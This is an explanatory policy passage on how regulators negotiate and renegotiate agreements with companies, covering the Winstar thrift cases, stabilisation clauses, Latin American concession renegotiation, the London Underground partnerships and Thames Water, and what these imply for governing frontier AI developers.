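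Such an agreement gives the state information and the company some certainty. It works where strict rules already exist, as in health care, because the company can gain relief from them by negotiating. A frontier developer that faces few binding rules on training or releasing models would have little reason to ask for relief. Utah's method could become more useful for frontier AI once a statute imposes duties that a developer wants to meet in its own way.

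### Do settlements make law in private?

Critics of settlements object that a company and an official can write rules affecting everyone without the debate a statute would get. In The Regulatory Review's *Revisiting the Nature of Regulation*, Yadin (2026) argues that agreements with companies are the core of all regulation. Even American car safety rules, which look like plain commands, rest on earlier agreements with manufacturers. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Meta agreed to review the privacy of every new product and to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. Previously, the law had mostly prohibited unfair or deceptive practices. Yadin writes that the settlement "essentially rewrote this legal framework".

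If this is right, companies still influence the drafting when a statute is chosen over a settlement, but they may do so at an earlier stage that is harder to see. The drafting of BT's undertakings was more open than that of many laws, because Ofcom published the offer, answered the objections and showed what it had changed.

Negotiated agreements can differ greatly in what happens when one side breaks them, so Yadin goes too far in concluding that the choice of legal instrument is "not that consequential". BT agreed to legal separation after Ofcom moved to require it, whereas a company can leave a purely voluntary agreement.

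A settlement can also leave the law unclear. Because the CMA never decided whether Google's plan was illegal, other browser companies learned little about what they may do. A court also doesn't test the authority's case before the company accepts the terms. BT noted in 2016 that undertakings require a much lower standard of evidence than compulsory separation. This makes settlements quicker, but it also lets an authority with a weak case extract terms from a company that cannot wait out a long dispute, such as an AI developer with a model waiting for release.

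How outsiders are treated depends largely on the procedure. Statutory consultation gave BT's and Google's rivals a chance to improve the terms, but all fifteen respondents failed to prevent Google's release from its commitments. Canada's rule that the Board must accept or reject a whole package encourages companies to settle, but makes it harder for an outsider to get one bad clause removed. The authority can reduce this trade-off by consulting on a draft while the parties are still willing to change it, as Ofcom and the CMA did.

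The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can also approve a settlement for only the parties that want it and let the others argue their case separately. It did so in six of the 17 contested settlements among the 39 that Doucet and Littlechild cite from earlier research. This works for prices because two customers can pay different tolls for the same pipeline. People who reject a settlement about a dangerous model face the same risk as those who accept it, so separate treatment does not work there. Those objectors need a right to have their objection decided before the terms take effect, and enough of the test results to make their case.

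## Whether a regulator can bind its successors

The officials who sign an agreement may leave office long before it ends, and their successors may want different terms. Courts in Britain and the United States are reluctant to let officials give away powers that a legislature granted for the public's benefit, but they are more willing to make a government pay when it breaks a promise.

### The rule against fettering discretion

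In *Ayr Harbour Trustees v Oswald* (1883), the trustees of a Scottish harbour had a statutory power to take land for harbour works. They took some of Oswald's land and, to reduce the compensation they owed him, promised never to build on it in a way that would cut his remaining property off from the harbour. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the promise was void. Parliament had granted the power so that the trustees could use it whenever the harbour needed it, and one set of trustees could not give it up on behalf of their successors. Lawyers call this the rule against fettering discretion.

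The rule does not prevent long contracts. In 1926 an electricity company tried to escape a promise not to charge more than the neighbouring Southport Corporation, arguing that the promise fettered its statutory power to set prices. The House of Lords enforced the promise. It might reduce the company's revenue, but it did not stop the company from supplying electricity, which Parliament had empowered it to do.

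By the same reasoning, an AI regulator with a statutory power to stop dangerous releases could probably sign a ten-year contract for testing facilities, but a promise never to use that power against one developer would almost certainly be void. A minister also could not guarantee that Parliament would leave the law unchanged, because no British parliament can bind the next.

### The American rule

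American legislatures can bind their successors to some extent, because the Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), Justice David Souter traced how judges came to worry that states would bargain away powers they needed. From the 1830s, the Court therefore refused to interpret a contract as giving up such a power unless it did so plainly. Under the modern version of this rule, the unmistakability doctrine, a government keeps its sovereign powers, such as taxing and regulating, unless it gives them up "in unmistakable terms".

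For example, the Jicarilla Apache Tribe leased land to oil companies in return for royalties and later taxed the oil they extracted. The companies objected that they had already agreed on a price. In 1982 the Court upheld the tax because the leases did not mention the tribe's power to tax, and the tribe could not give up that power by silence.

### How the savings institutions got their promises

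*Winstar* concerned thrifts, institutions that took deposits and made home loans. When interest rates rose in the late 1970s, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages. About 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. The federal fund that insured their deposits had $4.55 billion in reserves in 1985, but regulators estimated that closing every insolvent thrift would cost $15.8 billion.

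Regulators therefore persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing thrifts. The regulators could not afford to cover the losses in cash, so they offered favourable accounting. If a failing thrift owed $100 million more than its assets were worth, the buyer could record the gap as an asset called goodwill and count it towards its legally required capital reserves.

The buyer could also report higher profits in the early years. If it wrote off the $100 million of goodwill over 40 years, it would deduct $2.5 million a year. The failing thrift's old mortgages were worth about $100 million less than borrowers would eventually repay, and the buyer could record that difference as a gain over about seven years, or $14.3 million a year. Its reported annual profit would therefore be $11.8 million higher for the first seven years and $2.5 million lower for the next 33. The effects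 canceled out over the 40 years, but the early profits made the buyer look healthier than it was.

Three buyers later sued.

| Buyer | Year of the deal | What it took over | Accounting treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glendale | 1981 | A Florida thrift with a shortfall of $734 million | Goodwill written off over 40 years |
| Winstar | 1984 | A Minnesota thrift that would have cost the government about $12 million to close | Goodwill written off over 35 years |
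| Statesman | 1988 | Four thrifts in Florida and Iowa | Goodwill written off over 25 years, and $26 million of government money counted permanently as capital |

Glendale had a net worth of $277 million, and the takeover would have left it insolvent by about $460 million if it could not count the goodwill. The Court thought it would have been irrational for Glendale to risk its existence on a policy that regulators could change the next day, and agreed with the lower courts that the documents contained a binding promise.

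In 1989 Congress decided that such accounting had hidden the industry's losses and made the crisis worse. A new law required thrifts to hold core capital of at least 3% of their assets and phased out the use of goodwill to meet that requirement. Regulators seized and liquidated the Winstar and Statesman thrifts for having too little capital. Glendale survived by raising a large amount of private money.

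### A promise to pay if the law changes

The government argued that it had never unmistakably given up its power to change the rules. The Court ruled against the government by seven votes to two, but no majority of the justices agreed on the reasoning.

Souter, writing for four justices on this point, held that the thrifts did not need an unmistakable promise, because they were not asking for an exemption from the 1989 law. Congress remained free to change the rules, but the regulators had accepted the financial risk that it would. Souter used the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of a binding promise that it will rain tomorrow. Nobody can make it rain, so the promise can only mean that the speaker will pay if it stays dry.

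A company needs an unmistakable promise if the payment it seeks would work like an exemption from the new law, as a refund of every dollar of a new tax would. Damages for Glendale would not have excused it from holding real capital under the 1989 law, so depositors would still have had the protection that Congress intended.

Justice Antonin Scalia and two other justices thought this distinction artificial, since almost any contract is a promise to pay damages if one side does not perform. They applied the unmistakability doctrine and found that the thrifts had satisfied it, because a promise to regulate in a certain way only as long as the government chose would have been worthless.

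Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, objected that companies could now avoid the doctrine by asking for money instead of an exemption. He also pointed out that a court cannot know whether damages amount to an exemption until it has calculated them. This is a difficulty for AI. If a later law banned a developer's only model and the government had to pay all the profit the developer lost, the developer would be as well off as if it were exempt, but the public would still be safer because the model would be off the market.

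The ruling left the amounts to the lower courts, which took many years to decide them. The Congressional Research Service's *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand* counts 120 similar cases, with claims totaling $20 billion to $30 billion. By July 2001 the trial court had finished with only 15 of them, nine dismissed and six settled. That year an appeals court set aside Glendale's $909 million judgment, as FindLaw (2001) reported, and the trial court had to recalculate the damages. The last case ended in December 2015, according to the encyclopaedia article *United States v. Winstar Corp*. A payment 10 or 20 years later gives little protection to a company that would go bankrupt within months of a broken promise.

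The wording of the contract can also decide the case. Souter cited an earlier appeal in which another thrift lost because its agreement let the government change the capital rules without owing the thrift anything. A government can therefore offer a developer special treatment without promising to compensate it for new laws, as long as the contract clearly states that the developer bears that risk.

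### Stabilisation clauses

Investors in mines, oil fields and pipelines often want a more explicit promise, called a stabilisation clause, that protects them from changes in the host country's law during the contract. A "freezing" clause keeps the law as it was at signing. An "economic equilibrium" clause lets new laws apply but requires the government to make up the investor's loss, for example by cutting its taxes. If a new safety law would cost a pipeline company $8 million a year, the company can ignore the law under a freezing clause. Under an equilibrium clause, it must obey the law and the government owes it that amount each year.

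International arbitrators usually hear disputes over these clauses, so the host government cannot rely on its own courts to release it. But arbitrators have been cautious about interpreting the clauses broadly. Kuwait took over the American oil company Aminoil's concession in 1977, despite a clause protecting the concession's terms. The arbitrators ruled in 1982 that a state could give up its right to nationalise only if it did so expressly and for a limited time. They still awarded Aminoil about $180 million in compensation.

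The main objection to stabilisation clauses is that they deter governments from passing laws their citizens need, especially in poor countries that cannot afford the compensation. Amnesty International raised this objection in 2003 to the agreements for an oil pipeline from Azerbaijan through Georgia to Turkey. Later that year the pipeline company promised not to seek compensation for measures that a government reasonably needed to meet its treaty obligations on human rights, labour, health, safety or the environment. The company could still claim for other changes, such as a new tax.

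The US government had similarly argued in *Winstar* that large damages would discourage necessary regulation. Souter accepted that they might, but answered that all regulation has costs and that Congress had authorised the insurance fund to guarantee buyers against loss. Justice Stephen Breyer added that the same argument would apply to any public debt, since repaying it leaves less money for other purposes.

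These replies explain why the government should pay once it has made a promise, but not why it should make one. Suppose banning a model would cost its developer $2 billion and spare the public $6 billion in expected harm. The ban is worthwhile, but a government that has promised compensation must find $2 billion in its budget, and the $6 billion benefit will never appear there. Officials may therefore put off the ban until the harm has started.

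### What AI developers could claim

Few existing AI agreements would support a claim like Glendale's, because the government has promised the developers very little.

| Agreement | What the public authority promised | The developer's claim if a successor changed course |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with the US centre | No known promise about future regulation | None, since either side can leave |
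| White House accord | Nothing enforceable | None |
| Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon agreement | Payment for services | At most, money owed under the agreement |
| OpenAI's 2025 terms with Delaware | No objection to its reorganisation | Possible if the state tried to undo the reorganisation while OpenAI kept to the terms |
| Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements | Lower fines, or time to correct a violation | The strongest, but for a short period and a small sum |

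The Pentagon agreement is close to what Souter called a "humdrum" supply contract, such as one to buy food for the army. Such a contract does not limit any sovereign power, so the unmistakability doctrine does not apply. But federal contracts usually let the government end them for its own convenience, in which case it pays for work already done and some of the costs of stopping.

Utah's agreements are the nearest equivalent to *Winstar*, because the state promises one company particular treatment under its rules if the company accepts limits on a test. If Utah fined ElizaChat, the mental health app developer, without giving it the agreed 30 days, the company could argue that the state broke a specific promise. It might still have to overcome the state's immunity from lawsuits.

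A federal agency would need authority from Congress to give a frontier developer a promise like Glendale's. Federal law generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, and the testing centre, on $10 million a year, could not credibly insure a developer against losing billions. Without such authority, the centre can offer at most an understanding, which its next director can drop.

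### What a new administration can undo

A president can revoke an executive order with another order, as Trump did with Biden's. Trump's successor could do the same to the June 2026 framework for early access to models. The commerce secretary could also redirect the testing centre again, as happened when the two original testing agreements were renegotiated. Neither change would require a vote or compensation.

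Formal regulations last longer because an agency that wants to repeal one generally has to consult the public and give reasons that a court can review, which often takes more than a year. A statute is even harder to remove because Congress has to pass another. Congress could therefore make the testing centre more durable by establishing it in law. A draft bill of June 2026 would have done this, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. But the centre would write voluntary guidelines under that draft, so a later administration could keep it open and ask little of developers.

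An executive order cannot repeal a state law. In December 2025, Trump issued an order seeking a national policy framework to replace what he had called a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that overriding state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

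### What federal pre-emption would do to state terms

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection of federal efforts to impose such a ban. The vote was 99 to 1, and a later attempt to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

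On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a narrower proposal, the draft Great American AI Act. For three years, it would displace state laws on how companies build AI models, but leave states free to regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo an outside audit every six months. They would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

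The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no part of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September, though Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December.

The November elections changed the negotiations by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, and might proceed without Obernolte. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January must start again. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate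 bills require, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's requirement that developers publish and justify changes to their safety frameworks would then survive only if federal law included a similar one. Under the rewritten bill, by contrast, California could keep its requirement if it was stricter than the federal one. If Congress let the three-year pre-emption lapse, the state laws could apply again unless the states had repealed them. During a five-year agreement, a developer could therefore have to comply with state rules, then federal rules, then state rules again.

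Agreements that do not depend on AI laws would be safer. The attorneys general used their powers over charities to secure OpenAI's safety committee, and the June draft targeted laws written specifically for AI development. Utah's agreement with ElizaChat covers the use of a product, which the draft would have left to the states. OpenAI could still argue that a committee that can stop a release regulates how models are built, so the attorneys general would want Congress to expressly protect existing agreements.

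A state could also put safety terms in its purchasing contracts. In cases about labour law, the Supreme Court has let a state act like any other customer, but not use its purchases to punish companies for conduct unrelated to them. A state could therefore probably insist on testing the model it buys. Its legal case would be weaker if it refused to buy from developers that had not let it test all their other models.

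If Congress overrode a state agreement, the developer would have little recourse, because the constitutional ban on impairing contracts applies only to states and a claim like Glendale's requires a promise from the federal government.

### Should successors be bound?

Companies will agree to do more in exchange for a promise they can enforce. A developer might build secure testing facilities or accept a costly safeguard if it knew that the next administration could not withdraw what it got in return. Souter made a similar point about government contracts in general, warning that a government free to break its promises would pay more for everything it bought.

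But such a bargain can turn out badly, as it did in *Winstar*. The regulators were short of money, so they promised the goodwill rules instead, which would cost the government nothing until someone tried to correct them. Those rules weakened the reserves meant to protect depositors, and Congress had good reason to end them. An AI regulator that cannot afford enough testers could make the same mistake by offering a developer ten years of lighter rules in exchange for access to its models. Its officials would know even less about the models of ten years later than the thrift regulators knew about mortgages.

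A guarantee can also make a developer less careful. Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion on a model that would earn $1.3 billion, but there is a 30% chance that the government will ban the model without compensation. The expected revenue is $910 million, which is less than the model's cost, so the developer would choose something safer. If the government must replace the lost revenue after a ban, the developer can count on $1.3 billion and will build the riskier model.

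Safety duties need a different kind of protection, because the developer owes them to the government. An administration that dislikes a duty can simply stop enforcing it or agree to release the developer, which has little reason to sue to keep its own obligations. *Winstar* gives the public no remedy in that case. For a safety duty to outlast the officials who negotiated it, someone outside the administration, such as a state attorney general or an independent regulator, needs the right to enforce it. The agreement should also require that party's consent before the government can waive the duty.

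## How often utility agreements are renegotiated, and why

Officials can release a company from a duty without breaking any promise if the company agrees to new terms, and in some utility sectors this happens in most contracts. Renegotiation here means a change made during an agreement's life that the agreement did not provide for. A yearly price rise under the agreement's formula doesn't count, but replacing the formula halfway through does.

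Most of the evidence comes from concessions, which are contracts that give a company the right to run public infrastructure for a fixed period, often 15 to 30 years.

### Concessions in Latin America

The largest early study, Guasch's *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (World Bank, 2004), covers 942 contracts that 17 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000.

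| Sector | Contracts | Renegotiated by 2000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 273 | 3 | 1% |
| Energy | 256 | 25 | 10% |
| Transport | 276 | 151 | 55% |
| Water and sanitation | 137 | 102 | 74% |
| All | 942 | 281 | 30% |

Governments sold most telephone companies outright instead of granting concessions. Without telecommunications, the share is about 42%.

Contracts that were renegotiated reached that point an average of 2.2 years after the award (1.6 years in water and 3.1 in transport). These averages understate the time to renegotiation over a contract's whole life, because the count stopped in 2000. A contract signed in 1998 could enter the average only if the parties renegotiated it within about two years. For the same reason, the final share of renegotiated contracts was almost certainly higher than 30%. Even so, many companies and governments abandoned terms that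 were meant to last decades, and did so before the first large works could have been finished.

Companies asked for 61% of the renegotiations, governments for 26%, and both together for the rest. The results usually favoured the company. Prices rose in 62% of renegotiated contracts and fell in 19%. In 69% the company got more time to make promised investments, in 62% it could invest less, and in 38% the contract became longer. Governments sometimes gained too, with 18% of renegotiated contracts requiring earlier investment and 17% raising the company's annual payment to the state.

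### Why companies bid too low

A concession covers its costs when

*PQ* − *C* − *T* − *D* = *rK*,

where *P* is the price, *Q* the quantity sold, *C* operating costs, *T* taxes, *D* depreciation, *K* the capital invested and *r* the return investors could earn elsewhere. Many concession contracts promise to preserve this balance. The promise protects an honest investor, but it also gives a company that bid too little an argument for a higher price later.

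Suppose a water company would sell 100 million cubic metres a year, its annual costs, taxes and depreciation come to $60 million, and investors want 10% on $400 million. It needs revenue of $100 million a year, so it honestly bids $1 per cubic metre. A rival with the same costs bids 90 cents and wins. Two years later, the rival persuades the government to let it charge $1.05 for the remaining 18 years. At a 10% discount rate, the rival gives up about $17 million to gain about $34 million, and customers pay more than the first company would have charged.

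If every bidder expects to renegotiate, the contract goes to the company best at renegotiating, which may not be the most efficient. Guasch describes an airport concession whose winner promised to give the government nearly half of its revenue and to invest more than $1 billion. In other auctions, the winner offered to pay the state three to ten times what other bidders offered.

A government could refuse to renegotiate and let the company leave, but it would then have to admit failure and find a replacement. Of 2,485 private infrastructure projects agreed worldwide between 1990 and 2001, only 48 ended with the company leaving. Guasch thinks governments may be letting too few companies leave, because companies will keep making unrealistic bids until governments hold some of them to their promises.

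The terms of the contract and the institutions around it also made a large difference.

| Feature of the concession | Share renegotiated | Alternative | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price to customers won the contract | 60% | Highest payment to the government won | 11% |
| Company had to invest stated amounts | 70% | Company had to meet performance targets | 18% |
| Price cap | 42% | Price based on a permitted return | 13% |
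| No regulator existed | 61% | A regulator existed | 17% |
| Rules written only in the contract | 40% | Rules written in a statute | 17% |
| Competitive bidding, without telecommunications | 46% | Direct negotiation, without telecommunications | 8% |

A company that pays a large sum at the start has more to lose by abandoning the agreement. Investment requirements lead to disputes over what counts as investment; some companies wanted to include severance payments to staff.

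The mix of sectors accounts for most of the gap in the last row between auctioned and directly negotiated contracts. About 78% of the negotiated contracts outside telecommunications were in energy, where renegotiation was rare anyway. If every contract had faced the average rate for its sector, 20% of the negotiated contracts and 51% of the auctioned ones would have been renegotiated. Guasch also warns against concluding from the lower rate that it is better to negotiate directly with one company, as a government would with a frontier developer, because a company that negotiates alone can get generous terms at the outset and then has no reason to ask for more.

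Guasch used regressions that control for several differences between contracts, and estimated that competition for the contract raised the probability of renegotiation by 10 to 20 percentage points. The presence of a regulator had the largest effect, lowering the probability by 20 to 40 points. Choosing the winner by lowest price and using a price cap each raised it by 20 to 30 points. Economic shocks added 10 to 15 points, and elections added 3 to 5.

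### Testing for the effect of a regulator

A country that sets up a regulator may also have better courts and more careful officials, so anyone who simply compares countries could mistake their effects for the regulator's. Guasch, Laffont and Straub tried to separate these influences in *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (2002), and published a revised version in a journal in 2008.

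They start with a model in which a company learns its true costs only after signing. If its costs turn out to be high, it wants better terms, and it gets a chance to ask for them when the state fails to enforce the contract. In a follow-up paper, Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, write the probability of renegotiation as

(1 − *ν* − *ε*)(1 − *θπ*).

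Here *ν* is the chance that the company has low costs, *ε* is an economic shock (negative if it hurts the company), *π* is the chance that the state's spending on enforcement succeeds and *θ* is the quality of its institutions, which is at most 1. Suppose *ν* is 0.6, *θ* is 0.8, *π* is 0.5 and there is no shock. The probability of renegotiation is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. A recession that sets *ε* at −0.1 raises it to 30%. If the state then improves enforcement until *π* is 0.75, the probability falls to 20%. Better enforcement can therefore make companies less likely to profit from shocks that the government can't prevent.

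To test the model, the economists used 307 transport and water concessions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico from 1989 to 2000. The parties renegotiated 162 of them, and the 2002 paper examines the 53 cases that companies initiated. The economists counted each concession once for every year it was in force, which gave 1,267 observations. They then estimated a probit regression, which adds up the influences on a contract and converts the total into a probability of renegotiation that year. For example, a total of −1.5 means a 7% chance, and a factor that adds 0.5 to the total raises the chance to 16%.

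Companies were less likely to obtain a renegotiation where a regulator existed and where the civil service was competent. They were more likely to obtain one under a price cap, when the contract required investment, when all the finance was private, and as the contract grew older. Recessions also increased renegotiation. Renegotiation was somewhat more common in the years after national elections, though the evidence for this was weak.

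Contract terms can depend on a project's risk, however. A government might offer a minimum income guarantee only for a risky road, and the contract might then be renegotiated because of the risk rather than the guarantee. The economists therefore predicted each contract's terms from features such as its sector and the country's institutions, and used the predictions in place of the actual terms. The price cap's effect became stronger, which suggests that governments had tended to use caps on safer projects. Income guarantees were now associated with more renegotiation, and longer contracts and competitive bidding with less. Arbitration clauses had no clear effect.

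The regulator's effect lost statistical significance in three of the five versions of this second test. One reason may be that the economists also used the presence of a regulator to predict the contract terms. They admit that almost anything that predicts a contract's terms could also affect renegotiation directly, so the method cannot fully establish what causes renegotiation. The case for having a regulator in place before signing is good, but rests as much on the reasoning behind the model as on these estimates.

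The 2006 paper applies a similar approach to renegotiations that governments initiated. These were again less common where there was a regulator and more common under price caps, and an experienced, independent regulator mattered most where political opportunism was likely. A regulator with its own legal powers makes it harder for politicians to act as they did in two Brazilian cases. In Pernambuco, the regional government cut a road's tolls shortly before an election, and in Limeira, the mayor refused price increases that a previous administration had agreed to.

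### Later samples, and what they leave out

The Global Infrastructure Hub, which the G20 countries set up to encourage infrastructure investment, studied public–private partnerships around the world, which are long contracts in which a company builds or runs public infrastructure. The projects it studied had secured their finance between 2005 and 2015. The Hub found that 48 of 146 projects (33%) had been renegotiated. Almost 20% had been renegotiated by their fourth year and 45% by their tenth. A World Bank summary gives rates of 58% for Latin America and 42% for transport, so Latin America still had a high rate in a newer set of contracts.

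The most common cause was an increase in construction or operating costs, and the most common result was a change in prices, according to the Global Infrastructure Hub. The 45% figure is less certain than the 33% figure because only 50 of the projects had been running for more than eight years. Missing data could matter even more. The Hub's *PPP contract management* puts the whole sample at 250 projects, which leaves 104 without renegotiation data. The overall share renegotiated could therefore be anywhere from 19%, if none of those 104 were, to 61%, if all of them were.

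Counts also depend on how researchers classify each case. Guasch's book attributes 61% of requests to companies, but in the 307 concessions from the same World Bank data, companies initiated only 53 of 162 renegotiations (33%). In Brazil and Mexico, the government was almost always involved in starting them. Differences in the countries covered may explain part of the gap, but neither figure is firm evidence of which side usually reopens a contract.

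A contract's wording also affects the count. The same price increase after a drought counts as a renegotiation only if the contract has no clause for droughts. Hong Kong's electricity contracts would look very stable by this measure, because the parties made their largest changes when a contract expired. A low renegotiation rate can therefore mean that the drafters planned well, that the contract was short-term or that the company got what it wanted at the start.

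### Opportunism or sensible adaptation

These rates don't measure how many renegotiations were harmful. The peaks in the Latin American data coincide with events that no single company caused, such as Mexico's financial crisis around 1995, Brazil's devaluation in 1999 and Colombia's recession in 2000. A water company that had borrowed in dollars and collected its bills in a falling currency might have gone bankrupt without a price increase. Guasch accepts that some renegotiation is desirable but considers the rate he found too high for that to explain it.

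Research on French car parks is more favourable to renegotiation. De Brux, Beuve and Saussier, in *Renegotiations and Contract Renewals in Ppps. an Empirical Analysis*, reason that a city and a company would not choose to work together again if renegotiation had left them worse off. According to a summary by the Chaire EPPP, a French research group, they recorded how often, how soon and how extensively the parties to 252 expired contracts had made unplanned changes, then checked whether the city renewed the contract with the same company.

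*Renegotiations and Renewals of Public Contracts* (Beuve and Saussier, 2021) finds that renegotiation raises the chance of renewal up to a point, but only where the city has discretion in choosing the next company. This fits the idea that cities reward partners who adapt well. But a city with discretion can also reward a company that has grown too close to its officials, and renewal is little evidence of how drivers fared, since they had no part in renegotiating or renewing the contract. Still, the findings make it hard to treat every renegotiation as a failure.

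Both parties can gain from a change that somebody else pays for. Eduardo Engel, Ronald Fischer and Alexander Galetovic, economists who have studied Chile's road concessions, argue that governments use renegotiation to get around budget rules before elections. For example, a minister might want to add a $50 million interchange to a road that a company already operates. If the ministry pays, the cost counts against this year's budget, but if the company builds it in exchange for three more years of tolls, the minister can open the interchange before the election and drivers pay under a later government. The company is content because it doesn't have to compete for the extra work.

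Guasch counted only 10 renegotiations among Chile's 123 concessions, but 81 of those concessions were in energy. In transport, 6 of 27 were renegotiated. Engel and his colleagues also explain a type of change that neither side has a reason to resist, so a count of disputes would miss it. An AI regulator could make a similar bargain by relaxing a testing duty in exchange for cheap use of a model by government offices. The government would save money immediately, and people outside the agreement would bear the added risk.

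The same three economists proposed an auction that removes one common reason to renegotiate. Each company bids the present value of the toll revenue it wants, and the concession ends when the winner has collected that amount. If traffic is light, the company keeps the road for longer. Guasch recommends this method for roads.

A useful test of any change is whether the parties would have agreed to it before signing if they had foreseen the event that prompted it. A price increase after a currency collapse might pass, but one that only rescues an unrealistic bid would not. Applying the test requires someone independent of both sides who can examine the company's costs, and London tried to provide such a person by law.

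### The London Underground partnerships

London Underground signed three 30-year contracts in late 2002 and early 2003 for the maintenance and renewal of its tracks, trains, signals and stations. A separate contract covered its electricity network. Metronet, which was owned by five companies including Thames Water, took two of the three contracts, and Tube Lines took the other. London Underground continued to run the trains.

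The contracts relied heavily on formulas. London Underground paid each company a regular charge and adjusted it for measured performance. One measure converted delays into lost customer hours, so a signal failure that held up 2,000 passengers for 15 minutes counted as 500 hours. Other measures covered the condition of trains and stations and the journey times that the equipment made possible.

Nobody could price 30 years of work on old tunnels in advance, so the parties were to reset the terms every seven and a half years. If they couldn't agree on a price, they could turn to the PPP Arbiter, an office Parliament had created by statute in 1999. The arbiter was to work out what an efficient company following good industry practice would need to spend, whatever the actual company had spent. A company whose costs rose sharply could also ask for an extraordinary review between the planned ones.

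By 2007 Metronet was spending far more than it had forecast. Its owners were also its main contractors, so the firms that should have demanded lower costs were earning money from the work. Metronet asked the arbiter for £551 million in interim funding on one of its contracts. On 16 July he provisionally allowed £121 million, and two days later the company went into administration.

The trains kept running because the 1999 statute provided a special form of administration that put continued service first. Transport for London took over the work in May 2008. It had guaranteed 95% of Metronet's borrowing, which gave the banks little reason to watch the company closely. Central government provided £1.7 billion to help repay the banks. The National Audit Office estimated the direct loss to taxpayers at £170 million to £410 million, and blamed mainly Metronet's poor governance.

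Tube Lines lasted until its first planned review. It wanted £5.75 billion for the next seven and a half years, while London Underground expected to pay about £4 billion. In 2010 the arbiter set the price at £4.46 billion, and Transport for London then bought the company for £310 million. Within eight years, none of the three 30-year contracts was still privately held.

The arbiter refused to make customers pay for a company's inefficiency, as Guasch wanted Latin American governments to do. He could refuse partly because the trains would keep running if Metronet collapsed. But an arbiter can only set a fair price. He could not give Metronet the money to survive on it, and the public had already accepted most of the cost of failure by guaranteeing Metronet's debt.

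### Thames Water

Thames Water supplies about 16 million people and owes around £20 billion. Ofwat set the company's prices and performance targets for 2025 to 2030 in the latest water price review. Thames Water has since been trying to change how Ofwat enforces them while also negotiating over its debts, and its creditors have linked the two issues.

A rescue of Thames Water by the American investment firm KKR collapsed in May 2025. A group of creditors called London & Valley Water then made its own proposal. In March 2026 it presented what a source called a "best and final" offer, with nearly £3.4 billion of new equity and a write-off of almost a third of the debt (City AM, *Thames Water creditors offer 'best and final' rescue funding deal*). Reuters' *UK's Ofwat board split over approval for Thames Water rescue deal* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Ofwat's board was divided over whether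 to accept.

The dispute is largely about penalties. Ofwat was preparing to accept undertakings in place of new fines until 2030, so that Thames Water would spend the money on fixing the faults instead of paying it to the Treasury (City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal*). Ofwat and Thames were also renegotiating pollution and leakage targets one by one, aiming to suspend or substantially change them. Critics called the plan a "regulatory holiday". Environment Agency fines would still apply.

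There is a reasonable argument for some leniency, because fining a company with no money either takes money from repairs or pushes the company closer to collapse, and neither helps a polluted river. But the companies that met their targets paid for the work, and they will notice if a competitor for the same investors gets easier terms because it borrowed too much. A penalty formula also stops deterring a company that cannot pay, since the company expects the regulator to give way.

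In June 2026 Emma Reynolds, then environment secretary, said the plan from Thames Water's creditors did too little for customers and the environment. In September the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee wanted the plan dropped, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans for laws making it easier to take failing water companies into public ownership. By November the company's lenders had agreed to provide another £2.4 billion, enough to keep it running until autumn 2027, and creditors holding more than £12 billion of its debt had backed a plan to delay repayments until March 2028, according to LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due amid rescue deal talks*.

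The creditors made another final offer in December, described in LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*.

| Term | Earlier proposal | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of debt written off | 30% | 40%, or £6.4 billion |
| Fund for fixing poor performance | £858 million | £1.47 billion |
| Total spending in the regulatory period | £20.4 billion | £21.1 billion |

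In return for the fund, Ofwat would temporarily waive certain performance penalties. The creditors would take no dividends during a turnaround of nearly a decade, and the government would get a "golden share" that let it veto large asset sales and foreign takeovers. Thames Water's board supports the plan. Ofwat was still reviewing it in December, and it must consult the public for three months before approving any deal.

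The delay has helped the public in one respect, since the creditors improved an offer they had called final. They did so after ministers made a state takeover of the company more credible. The law already provides a special administration regime that would keep the water running, much as one kept Metronet's trains running. The government's reluctance to use it probably strengthened the creditors' position earlier in the talks.

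### Findings that should carry over to AI

The clearest danger is the equivalent of a low bid, since a developer can promise more than it intends to deliver to win a government contract or avoid a stricter law. OpenAI's agreements with its outside evaluators fell short of its chief executive's earlier pledge. No contract changed, but the incentive resembles that of the company that bid 90 cents. A government should be suspicious of a developer that offers far more than its rivals and ask what that developer has already put in place.

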